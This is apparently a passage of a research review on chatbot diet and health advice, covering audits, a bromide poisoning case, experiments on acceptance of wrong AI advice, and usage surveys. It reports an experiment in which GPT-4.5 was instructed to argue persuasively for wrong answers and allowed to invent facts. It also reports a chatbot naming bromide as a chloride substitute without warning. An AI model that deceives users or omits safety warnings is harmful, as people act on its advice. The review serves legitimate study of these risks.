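One remedy is for a chatbot to ask for details before answering, as Claude did in nine of its 30 replies to the first three marathon questions. But the grading rules counted any topic missing from such a reply as an omission, so a chatbot that asked for details could score worse than one that guessed.

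Average scores can hide the most serious failures. An answer that scores five out of five for accuracy, clarity and empathy but one out of five for safety still averages four, even if the advice could put someone in hospital. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, proposes that a serious safety concern should act as a veto, regardless of the other scores. The proposal is for cancer patients, for whom fasting or a restrictive diet can directly affect safety, but it applies equally to a pregnant woman who asks about seaweed.

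### The man who replaced his salt with bromide

Advice can also be true for one purpose and dangerous for another. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. They diagnosed bromism, or poisoning by bromide, once a common ingredient of sedatives. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

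As the man improved, he explained that he had read about the harm table salt (sodium chloride) can do and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

His doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so what it told him is unknown. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They write that he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context mattered. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, which they would expect a medical professional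 to do.

Some later accounts are more definite than the clinical report. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) says the man followed the chatbot's advice, and Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot suggested the swap. Either account may be right, but he may also have read a correct statement about cleaning products and applied it to his food. In that case, the answer's main failure was not warning him against eating bromide.

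Newer chatbots have handled the question better. When the journalist Nate Anderson asked the free version of ChatGPT how to replace chloride in his diet, it first asked what he was trying to achieve, and it listed bromide only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting (*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, 2025). In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). None recommended bromide as a salt substitute, but Illingworth found that the chatbots left things out.

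Both retests were informal, and they covered a mistake that had already been in the news. A chatbot that no longer makes that mistake could still mishandle another unusual substitution. One poisoning also can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many people have asked similar questions without being harmed, or have become ill without telling a doctor about the chatbot.

### Compared with dietitians and influencers

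The advice people get from sources other than chatbots also contains mistakes. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared an early version of ChatGPT with Dutch dietitians, who supplied questions their clients often asked along with their own answers. Other dietitians and experts graded both sets of answers without knowing that a chatbot was involved. ChatGPT got significantly higher overall grades on five of the eight questions, and the dietitians did on none.

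The researchers chose those eight questions from a set of 20 by removing the 12 that contained information about specific medical conditions. The comparison therefore left out the kind of question where a dietitian's training should matter most, and where newer chatbots still gave unsafe answers in 2026. The dietitians also answered only in writing and could not ask the client anything. ChatGPT's good result is still believable for general questions. *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?* (Ludlam-Raine, 2025), a dietitian's review of answers from ChatGPT and Google, similarly describes AI as a reasonable starting point that often gets broad principles right.

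Chatbots are harder to compare with influencers because the studies measured different things. The popular Brazilian Instagram accounts that Marocolo and colleagues assessed averaged 39 percent of the possible points for quality, while 84 percent of the chatbot answers about vegetarian and vegan diets passed a safety test. These figures do not show that chatbots are twice as good, since an account with mediocre marks for quality might never post anything dangerous.

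The two studies' findings on references can't be compared directly either. Marocolo and colleagues checked whether a reference supported the post's claim. The *BMJ Open* auditors scored whether the chatbots' references were complete and accurate, so a reference could score perfectly even if it had little to do with the advice. A fair test would have the same experts grade influencers' posts and chatbots' answers on the same question, such as eggs and cholesterol, for errors and omissions.

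Even then, influencers would have the advantage of choosing their subjects. A trainer who knows nothing about kidney disease can avoid posting about it, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever people ask, and the audited chatbots hardly ever refused to answer.

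## Whether people accept wrong AI advice as readily as right advice

The chatbot error rates in the audits would matter much less if people reliably doubted wrong answers and accepted right ones. Few experiments have tested this with both correct and wrong advice, and only some of those concern health. In most of the experiments, people accept correct advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but they still accept over half of the wrong advice.

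### Lay ratings of good and poor medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site. An American football player, for example, asked how to tape his fingers to prevent injury. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, and four physicians judged whether each of its answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). An answer counted as high-accuracy if at most two physicians said "maybe" and none said "no", and as low-accuracy if most said "maybe" or "no". Fifty-six percent of the AI answers were high-accuracy and 44 percent were low-accuracy.

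Three groups of about 100 lay people then took part in separate experiments. Each participant saw ten questions with answers, drawn from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. The first group tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did no better than guessing. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them, judging validity as yes or no and everything else on a scale from 1 to 5.

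| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from doctors' answers on any of the three. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer (p = 0.094).

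Participants called low-accuracy AI answers valid almost as often as high-accuracy ones (87 percent compared with 95 percent). If they accepted every answer they called valid, and saw the two kinds in the proportions GPT-3 produced, 42 percent of the answers they accepted would be low-accuracy, only slightly below the 44 percent they would get by accepting everything.

Ratings of high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly for validity (p = 0.12), trust (p = 0.16) or completeness (p = 0.18). Participants may still have seen a difference, since all six ratings favored the high-accuracy answers, and with only 30 answers of each kind the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

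### Doubts about the "low-accuracy" answers

A more serious problem is that the low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong. An answer could count as low-accuracy if it was rated "Maybe", which meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, so someone who called it valid was not necessarily mistaken. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the study, calls this advice potentially harmful, but the physicians graded accuracy, completeness and how definite the advice was, not harm.

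The physicians also knew that they were grading AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to grade answers without knowing the source, AI answers averaged 8.11 out of 9 for accuracy and doctors' answers 8.24, an insignificant difference. Physicians who knew the source gave AI answers 7.00 and doctors' answers 8.12. Physicians may therefore have graded some answers down because an AI wrote them.

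Doctors' replies on a website may also be a weak standard of comparison. The reply about taping fingers contained several typing errors, and participants found doctors' answers harder to understand than AI answers. Length does not explain the preference for AI, since doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the two kinds of AI answer averaged 44 and 40. But a doctor seeing a patient in person can ask questions and clear up a confusing sentence, so people who preferred GPT-3 to these replies might not prefer it to their own doctor.

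GPT-3 is also several generations old. Newer chatbots make fewer errors, but their longer and more polished answers could make the remaining errors harder to spot. Participants only imagined being the patient, so the score of 3.85 for following low-accuracy advice is based on their guesses about how they would behave.

### Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice

Wadhwa and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions by asking Indian health workers whether they would follow answers from chatbots with four voices. In scenarios with a clear correct answer, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers said they would follow 84.7 percent of correct answers and 58.7 percent of incorrect ones. With the chatbot that spoke for the health department, they said they would follow 90.5 percent of correct answers and 9.1 percent of incorrect ones.

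These rates can go into the over-trust formula with an assumed accuracy of 80 percent, which is close to the 84 percent of answers about vegetarian and vegan diets that passed a safety test. For all four voices together, the share of followed advice that is wrong would be

(0.587 × 0.2) / (0.847 × 0.8 + 0.587 × 0.2) ≈ 0.15,

and for the official voice it would be

(0.091 × 0.2) / (0.905 × 0.8 + 0.091 × 0.2) ≈ 0.025.

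The table gives the same calculation for each voice.

| Voice | Followed if correct | Followed if wrong | Discrimination | Share of followed advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 84.7% | 58.7% | 26 points | 15% |
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26 points | 15% |
| What peers do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 30 points | 14% |
| A peer's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15 points | 23% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81 points | 2.5% |

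Out of every 100 answers, workers given the official voice would follow 72 correct ones and about two wrong ones. At the overall rates, they would follow 68 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. The official voice therefore made workers less likely to follow wrong advice without making them reject more good advice. With the peer's story, 23 percent of the advice they followed would be wrong, a higher share than if they followed answers at random.

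A more accurate chatbot could protect people just as well. At the overall acceptance rates, it would have to be right about 96.5 percent of the time to reduce the share of accepted advice that is wrong to 2.5 percent.

The official voice's advantage is large, but its size is uncertain. The 9.1 percent appears to be one wrong answer followed out of 11, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that result reaches 41 percent. Even at 41 percent, one in ten of the answers that workers followed would be wrong, a smaller share than at the overall rates. In scenarios where official guidance clashed with local realities, workers followed 7.1 percent of the official voice's wrong answers, apparently one out of 14, so the advantage doesn't depend on a single set of questions.

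### A test with wrong exercise advice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to fitness advice in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for invented people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Pilates is the better choice for her, though many people would choose resistance training.

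Most participants saw an AI suggestion with a written explanation on each of 14 tasks, while a comparison group had no AI. The researchers made the suggestion right on ten tasks and wrong on four. Each wrong suggestion was the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake, because a random error would have been too obvious.

When the AI suggested the wrong exercise, participants chose it 54 to 59 percent of the time, depending on how the AI explained its suggestion. Those figures overstate the AI's influence, because some participants would have made the same mistake without it. But the wrong suggestions did roughly halve how often people found the best exercise, from 29 percent without AI to 14 percent with it.

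Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often participants followed the correct suggestions, but their other figures allow an estimate. With AI, participants were right 56 percent of the time. If that figure covers all 14 tasks, as the paper's definition of accuracy implies, the rate for correct suggestions was

(0.56 − (4/14) × 0.14) / (10/14) ≈ 0.73.

Participants would then have accepted about 73 percent of correct suggestions and 57 percent of wrong ones, a discrimination of 16 points.

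Participants still did better with the AI than without it. People without AI were right only 31 percent of the time, so good advice could correct more answers than bad advice could spoil. On these figures, an AI that was right on just over a quarter of the tasks would have done as much good as harm. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is reasonable when a mistake means a less suitable exercise, but not if one suggestion in ten could injure someone.

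None of the four styles of explanation made people significantly less likely to accept wrong suggestions, even when they had to choose an exercise before seeing the AI's choice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions that paired wrong AI suggestions with "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported that these features significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but that people liked them less.

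### Decisions about when to seek care

AI advice can fail to improve decisions if people ignore good advice or follow bad advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 600 lay people in Germany read symptom descriptions written by patients and decided whether the symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or treatment at home. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. With ChatGPT, the share stayed almost the same, at 54.8 percent before and 54.2 percent after.

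Most people in the ChatGPT group kept their first decision. Of the 36 who started with a correct decision and then read wrong advice, 14 switched to a wrong one. The paper reports that correct advice led 38 people to switch from a wrong decision to a correct one. This conflicts with its other figures, because only 50 people in the group changed their decision and 14 of them changed for the worse, which leaves at most 36. The overall accuracy figures suggest that ChatGPT's advice corrected about 12 people, roughly as many as it misled.

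ChatGPT mostly made people more cautious. After reading its advice, 39 people chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care, and the share who recognised that they could treat a problem at home fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. Such mistakes waste appointments, whereas wrongly calling a daily egg safe errs towards too little caution.

Rejecting a chatbot's advice altogether isn't a good solution either. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of symptom assessment. Language models were right 57.8 to 76.0 percent of the time and lay people 47.3 to 62.4 percent, so someone who always followed a model might decide slightly better than someone who never did.

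Participants in the German trial read advice that the researchers had obtained for them, whereas real users must describe their own symptoms and may leave out something important. Bean and colleagues, at Oxford, had members of the public use a language model as a medical assistant in ten clinical scenarios, and scored whether they identified the condition and what to do about it. This test is closer to ordinary use, but a wrong decision could come from either a poor description of the symptoms or misplaced trust.

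### When people find out that the advice was wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot after it has misled them a few times. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others.

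In one experiment, a chatbot answered four questions for each of 420 students, then on a fifth argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident about. Students who had been told the right answer after each of the first four questions gave in 67 percent of the time if the chatbot had always been right, and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody had told these students that the chatbot's earlier answers were wrong, so four wrong answers did not make them more careful.

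Diet advice usually gives people this second kind of experience. Jones and colleagues mention it as a case where feedback may come late. Our reader may not have another cholesterol test for months, and if the result is worse, she won't know whether to blame the eggs, the butter or a missed tablet. In the meantime, a chatbot can keep giving her bad advice without losing her trust.

The experiment probably exaggerates how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is, because the researchers told this one to be as convincing as possible and allowed it to invent facts. The students also had no personal stake in the answers.

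### How much people discriminate

The table lists experiments that measured acceptance of both correct and wrong advice. Some figures are estimates. For example, those for the experiment by Kim and colleagues on difficult medical questions are estimated from how often people agreed with the AI and how often they answered correctly.

| Experiment | Accepted if correct | Accepted if wrong | Discrimination |
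|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, questions students felt unsure about | 76% | 82% | −6 points |
| Shekar and colleagues, answers called valid | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise choices | about 73% | about 57% | 16 points |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, clear-cut scenarios | 85% | 59% | 26 points |
| Kim and colleagues, answers without hedges | about 95% | about 67% | 28 points |
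| Jones and colleagues, questions students felt sure about, without feedback | 81% | 48% | 33 points |

These experiments define acceptance differently, so small differences between rows are not informative. But people seem better at telling right advice from wrong when they know something about the subject or can look it up. The health workers had training, and participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could search the internet. The students could hardly tell good arguments from bad ones on questions they were unsure about, which are the questions people are most likely to ask a chatbot.

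The students' results also suggest that a conversation can help people judge a chatbot's answers. On questions the students felt sure about, and without feedback, correct arguments persuaded them more often than wrong ones did. When the chatbot stated an answer without arguing for it, they accepted 25 percent of correct answers and 32 percent of wrong ones. Arguing for a wrong answer may have exposed its weaknesses. However, this analysis was exploratory, and longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

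### Whether the problem is particular to AI

People also accept wrong advice from other people. Young women in Rheu's pilot study found a false claim about apricot seeds fairly credible, and no AI was involved. The health workers accepted more wrong answers when a chatbot attributed them to a colleague, which suggests they might trust a real colleague just as much.

Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers and found that participants followed the AI 83 percent of the time and other people 65 percent of the time. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so people may have followed the AI more often because it argued better. Higher acceptance also doesn't mean that people were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

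There is some evidence that people distinguish less between right and wrong advice when they believe it comes from AI. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants saw all the answers labelled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. With the doctor label, trust averaged 4.55 for high-accuracy AI answers and 4.09 for low-accuracy ones, a gap of 0.46 points. With the AI label, the averages were 4.10 and 3.93, a gap of 0.17. The paper does not report a test of whether these gaps differed, so the difference could be due to chance. However, an AI notice also narrowed the gap between true and false posts in the Weibo experiment on health rumours.

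No experiment covered here establishes whether people accept wrong AI advice as readily as right advice. Shekar and colleagues did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so they could not measure whether participants noticed the poor ones. A direct test would use correct and incorrect advice from both dietitians and chatbots on the same questions, and label half of each kind as AI-written.

### Who discriminates better

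Trusting a chatbot more does not help people judge its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, reports that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Similarly, in the exercise experiment, participants who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, made more correct choices overall (r = 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong suggestions (r = 0.22).

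Knowing how chatbots work may help people avoid accepting wrong advice. When the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate, and so were more confident people. Whether the chatbot had a warm manner made no significant difference. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, but this is an advantage only if they resist wrong advice more than correct advice.

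Knowledge of the subject also helps people reject wrong advice, but perhaps less than one might expect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0 percent of the time and crowd workers 75.5 percent. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Each made decisions on 16 questions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers and references were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on some of its mistakes.

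## How often people check AI health advice and act on it

In most of the experiments, people accepted more than half of the wrong advice, but they were usually judging invented cases or questions that a researcher had chosen. Surveys can ask what people did with AI advice about their own health, but none of the surveys described here recorded whether the advice was correct, so they don't show how often people were right to act on it.

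### How many people ask, and about what

About a third of American adults ask chatbots about health. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults for *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) and found that 32 percent had done so in the past year. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34 percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share of adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17 percent to 29 percent in the two years to May 2026 (KFF, 2026).

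Speed is the most common reason people give for asking AI about their health. In KFF's March poll, 65 percent of users said getting quick information or support was a major reason, and 41 percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and a fifth used them to understand lab results.

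None of the eight reasons mentions food or exercise, although other surveys suggest that both are popular subjects. In a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults, 59 percent of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about physical symptoms (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). One in five adults uses chatbots for diet and fitness information, according to Good Morning America's account of a Pew Research Center survey (2026).

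The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *New Survey Signals National Nutrition Crisis as Misinformation Outpaces Evidence-Based Care* (2026) gives a higher figure. One in three of its 1,000 respondents had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to generate a nutrition or weight-loss plan, even though making a plan is only one way of getting diet information. The Academy may have counted people who had made a plan only once, while Pew asked what people use chatbots for. The Academy represents dietitians, published the survey to launch a campaign promoting their services, and gave few details of how it found its respondents.

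### Helpful answers and moderate trust

Nearly all users find the answers at least somewhat helpful, but how much they seem to trust them depends on the survey question. In an October 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026), 18 percent of users called chatbots' health information highly accurate. In March 2026, KFF found that 69 percent of people who used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information.

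| Survey | What users rated | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Helpfulness | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| KFF, March 2026 | Trust | 69% | No such option | 31% |
| Raynes and Maese | Trust | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Accuracy | 18% | About 59% | 23% |

The two surveys may have found the same mild trust, despite their different figures. KFF offered four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", with no neutral option. The survey by Raynes and Maese let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted AI. If all of those people had instead chosen "a fair amount", 66 percent would have counted as trusting it. Only 4 percent of users in that survey strongly trusted the information.

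People can also value an answer for reasons other than accuracy. In Pew's October survey, 48 percent of users called chatbots' health information highly convenient, and 41 percent called it very or extremely easy to understand. Among frequent users, 45 percent called it highly accurate, compared with 13 percent of those who asked sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may have learned from experience that the answers were good, or they may ask more often because they already trusted the answers.

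Many users also trust themselves to catch mistakes. In KFF's May poll, 69 percent of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true AI health information from false, compared with 51 percent of those who used it less often or never. The acceptance rates in experiments give little support for that confidence.

### Who then sees a professional

In KFF's March poll, 42 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 58 percent of those who had asked about their mental health. Not following up is often reasonable, since someone who asks for a high-fibre breakfast doesn't need an appointment. And people who did see a doctor may have booked the appointment before asking AI and never mentioned the chatbot.

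Raynes and Maese asked more directly whether AI advice had replaced a visit, and 14 percent of recent users said it had led them to skip one in the past 30 days. The published estimate that this represents 14 million adults looks too high. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a release about the same survey, reports that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14 percent of 66 million is about nine million.

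More people use AI alongside a doctor than instead of one. In the same survey, 59 percent of recent users had done their own research with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56 percent had done so afterwards. Eleven percent said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out advice that users didn't recognise as unsafe, such as an answer about eggs that fails to mention diabetes.

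### Less checking and less following

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked people whether they had checked the advice and whether they had followed it. In May 2024 they surveyed 297 people in several countries through Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for pay. All had looked for health information online in the previous year, and 63 had used a chatbot for this. A third of those 63 had asked about diet and a third about fitness.

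For each kind of source, participants reported whether they had cross-checked its information and whether they had followed its advice. The last column of the table shows the smallest possible number who followed a source's advice without checking any of its information, calculated by subtracting the number who checked from the number who followed.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed | Followed without checking, at least |
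|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% | 14% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% | 34% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 14% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% | 36% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% | 29% |

The chatbot figures come from very few people, only 62 of the 63 judging by the percentages. Twelve had checked the advice and 30 had followed it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 11 to 31 percent for checking and 36 to 61 percent for following. If one more person had followed the advice, the rate for chatbots would have matched the rate for social media. The gaps between chatbots and search engines are harder to attribute to chance.

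Chatbot users checked the advice less and followed it less than people who used other sources. Neither over-trust nor caution alone explains this, because over-trust would lead people to follow the advice more and caution would lead them to check it more. Trust ratings don't explain it either, because the median rating for trustworthiness was four out of five for every source.

One explanation is that checking often leads to following. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice about eggs may act on it only after finding the same advice on a hospital's website. In the survey, people who felt more capable of using online health information were slightly more likely to check a chatbot's advice (a correlation of 0.12) and to follow it (0.14). Other users may have only wanted to know what a word on a lab report meant, so they had no advice to follow. Some may have dismissed an answer without checking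 it.

Another possibility is that people had simply asked chatbots fewer questions. Yun and Bickmore did not ask how often people checked, so someone who had used a search engine all year had more chances to say yes. If a person checks each answer with probability c, the chance of having checked at least once after n answers is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

With c = 5 percent, that chance is 19 percent after four answers and 49 percent after 13, close to the figures for chatbots and search engines. But the same calculation doesn't fit the figures for following advice. If 48 percent of people followed at least one of four answers, 88 percent should have followed at least one of 13, far more than the 63 percent who followed advice from search engines. Frequency of use is therefore at most part of the explanation.

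Differences between participants look more like simple over-trust. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI were slightly less likely to check online health information (correlation −0.13) and slightly more likely to follow it (0.13). These correlations cover all online sources together, so they may not hold for chatbots alone.

The people who checked chatbot answers mostly used Google searches and established health websites. None mentioned asking a health professional, although that was the most common way of checking information from search engines.

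More recent surveys don't establish how often people check AI advice. In its May 2026 poll, KFF found that 36 percent of people who used social media for health usually followed up with a doctor to verify what they saw, and 35 percent usually consulted another online source. KFF asked only social media users these questions, according to its published questionnaire (KFF, 2026).

### Acting on advice from a source they distrust

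Surveys about social media seem to show that many people act on information they distrust. According to HealthDay's *Most U.S. Adults Report Health-Related Engagement With Social Media* (2026), Yale researchers analysed answers from 7,278 adults in a 2024 national survey. Among social media users, 21.6 percent had made health decisions based on what they saw there, and 77.7 percent believed they had encountered false or misleading health information. The journal that published the study concluded that people were making decisions despite their distrust, in a press release reprinted in Scimex's *People don't trust health information on social media*.

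Those totals don't prove it, because they add up to 99.3 percent, so the people who made decisions and the people who saw false information could be two separate groups. That is unlikely. If the two answers were unrelated, about 17 percent of users would have given both. But even people who gave both answers may have acted only on the posts they believed, for example by following a dietitian they trust while considering most diet posts nonsense.

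The Academy's survey has the same limitation. It found that 46 percent of respondents had acted on nutrition advice from influencers. Nutrition Insight's *US consumers turn to unaccredited nutrition advice from social media influencers* reports that 43 percent did not trust AI for nutrition advice and a third had used it to make a plan. These last two groups may not overlap.

KFF's March poll is better evidence because it reports trust among users. Thirty-one percent of those who had asked AI about physical health, or about 9 percent of all adults, did not trust it to be reliable on health. Some people therefore ask AI about health despite distrusting it, but the poll doesn't show how many of them acted on the answers.

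One reason is that diet advice seems to carry little risk. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a survey of 1,000 adults in May 2026, 62.9 percent would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, but 31.8 percent said the same of dietary advice. Someone who thinks chatbots are often wrong can still reasonably use one for dinner ideas, since one bad meal does little harm.

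Acting on a chatbot's health advice can be risky, as it was for the man who ate bromide. *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes a financial adviser who followed a high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet for several weeks on a chatbot's recommendation before he remembered that his doctor had told him to eat less animal protein because he had kidney stones. When he told the chatbot, it advised him to stop. The article also quotes Tiller, who audited chatbot answers, as saying that 72 percent of the 50 nutrition answers would have been ineffective or harmful if followed.

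People also have more reason to accept advice unchecked when checking it is expensive or difficult. Suppose two people think a chatbot's answer has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. If a doctor's appointment costs the first person $100 in money and time, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $400, since a quarter of $400 is $100. If the appointment costs the second person $300, the threshold is $1,200. The second person will therefore act on more unchecked advice, even though both trust the chatbot equally.

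Many users turn to AI because they cannot afford professional care. In KFF's March poll, 19 percent said this was a major reason for using AI, as did 32 percent of those with incomes below $40,000. Raynes and Maese found a wider gap between income groups. Among recent users with household incomes below $24,000, 32 percent had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

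People may also make an exception for an answer they hoped to hear. The New York Times article describes a 76-year-old vegan whose doctor recommended chicken and steak for protein, then, short of vegan suggestions, told her to try ChatGPT. It gave her menus with lentils, quinoa and chia seeds, which she called "a cookbook tailored for me". Those menus may well have been sound, but her question excluded the meat her doctor had first recommended. Similarly, someone who asks how to keep eggs in her diet, rather than whether to, is more likely to get an answer she will want to follow.

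### What logs and diaries would add

Self-reports can be inaccurate. People forget what they looked up months ago, and some may claim to check more than they do because checking sounds responsible. They may also not know they have used AI. KFF points out that search engines, which 68 percent of adults used for health advice in the past year, may show AI-generated summaries. Someone who followed one of these summaries might report following advice from Google.

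Chat logs would record the exact question and answer, so experts could grade the advice and researchers could see whether the user challenged it. Logs that included browsing would also show whether the user opened a reference or searched for a second opinion. But they wouldn't show whether the user asked a doctor or what the user ate.

Researchers could fill that gap with a daily diary, asking her each evening what she had eaten and whether she had checked any advice. The questions might remind her to check, so the study would need a comparison group that kept no diary or answered fewer questions. Researchers could also watch people search. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, participants thought aloud as they used AI search summaries, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa. This method can reveal why someone accepts an answer, though people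 may be more careful when a researcher is watching.

A study combining logs, diaries and expert grading would measure how often people accept correct and incorrect advice in ordinary life. It would have to be fairly large. If 16 percent of answers were unsafe, as in the test of questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, 1,000 logged answers would include about 160 unsafe ones, or only about 80 per group if half of the users kept a diary and half did not.
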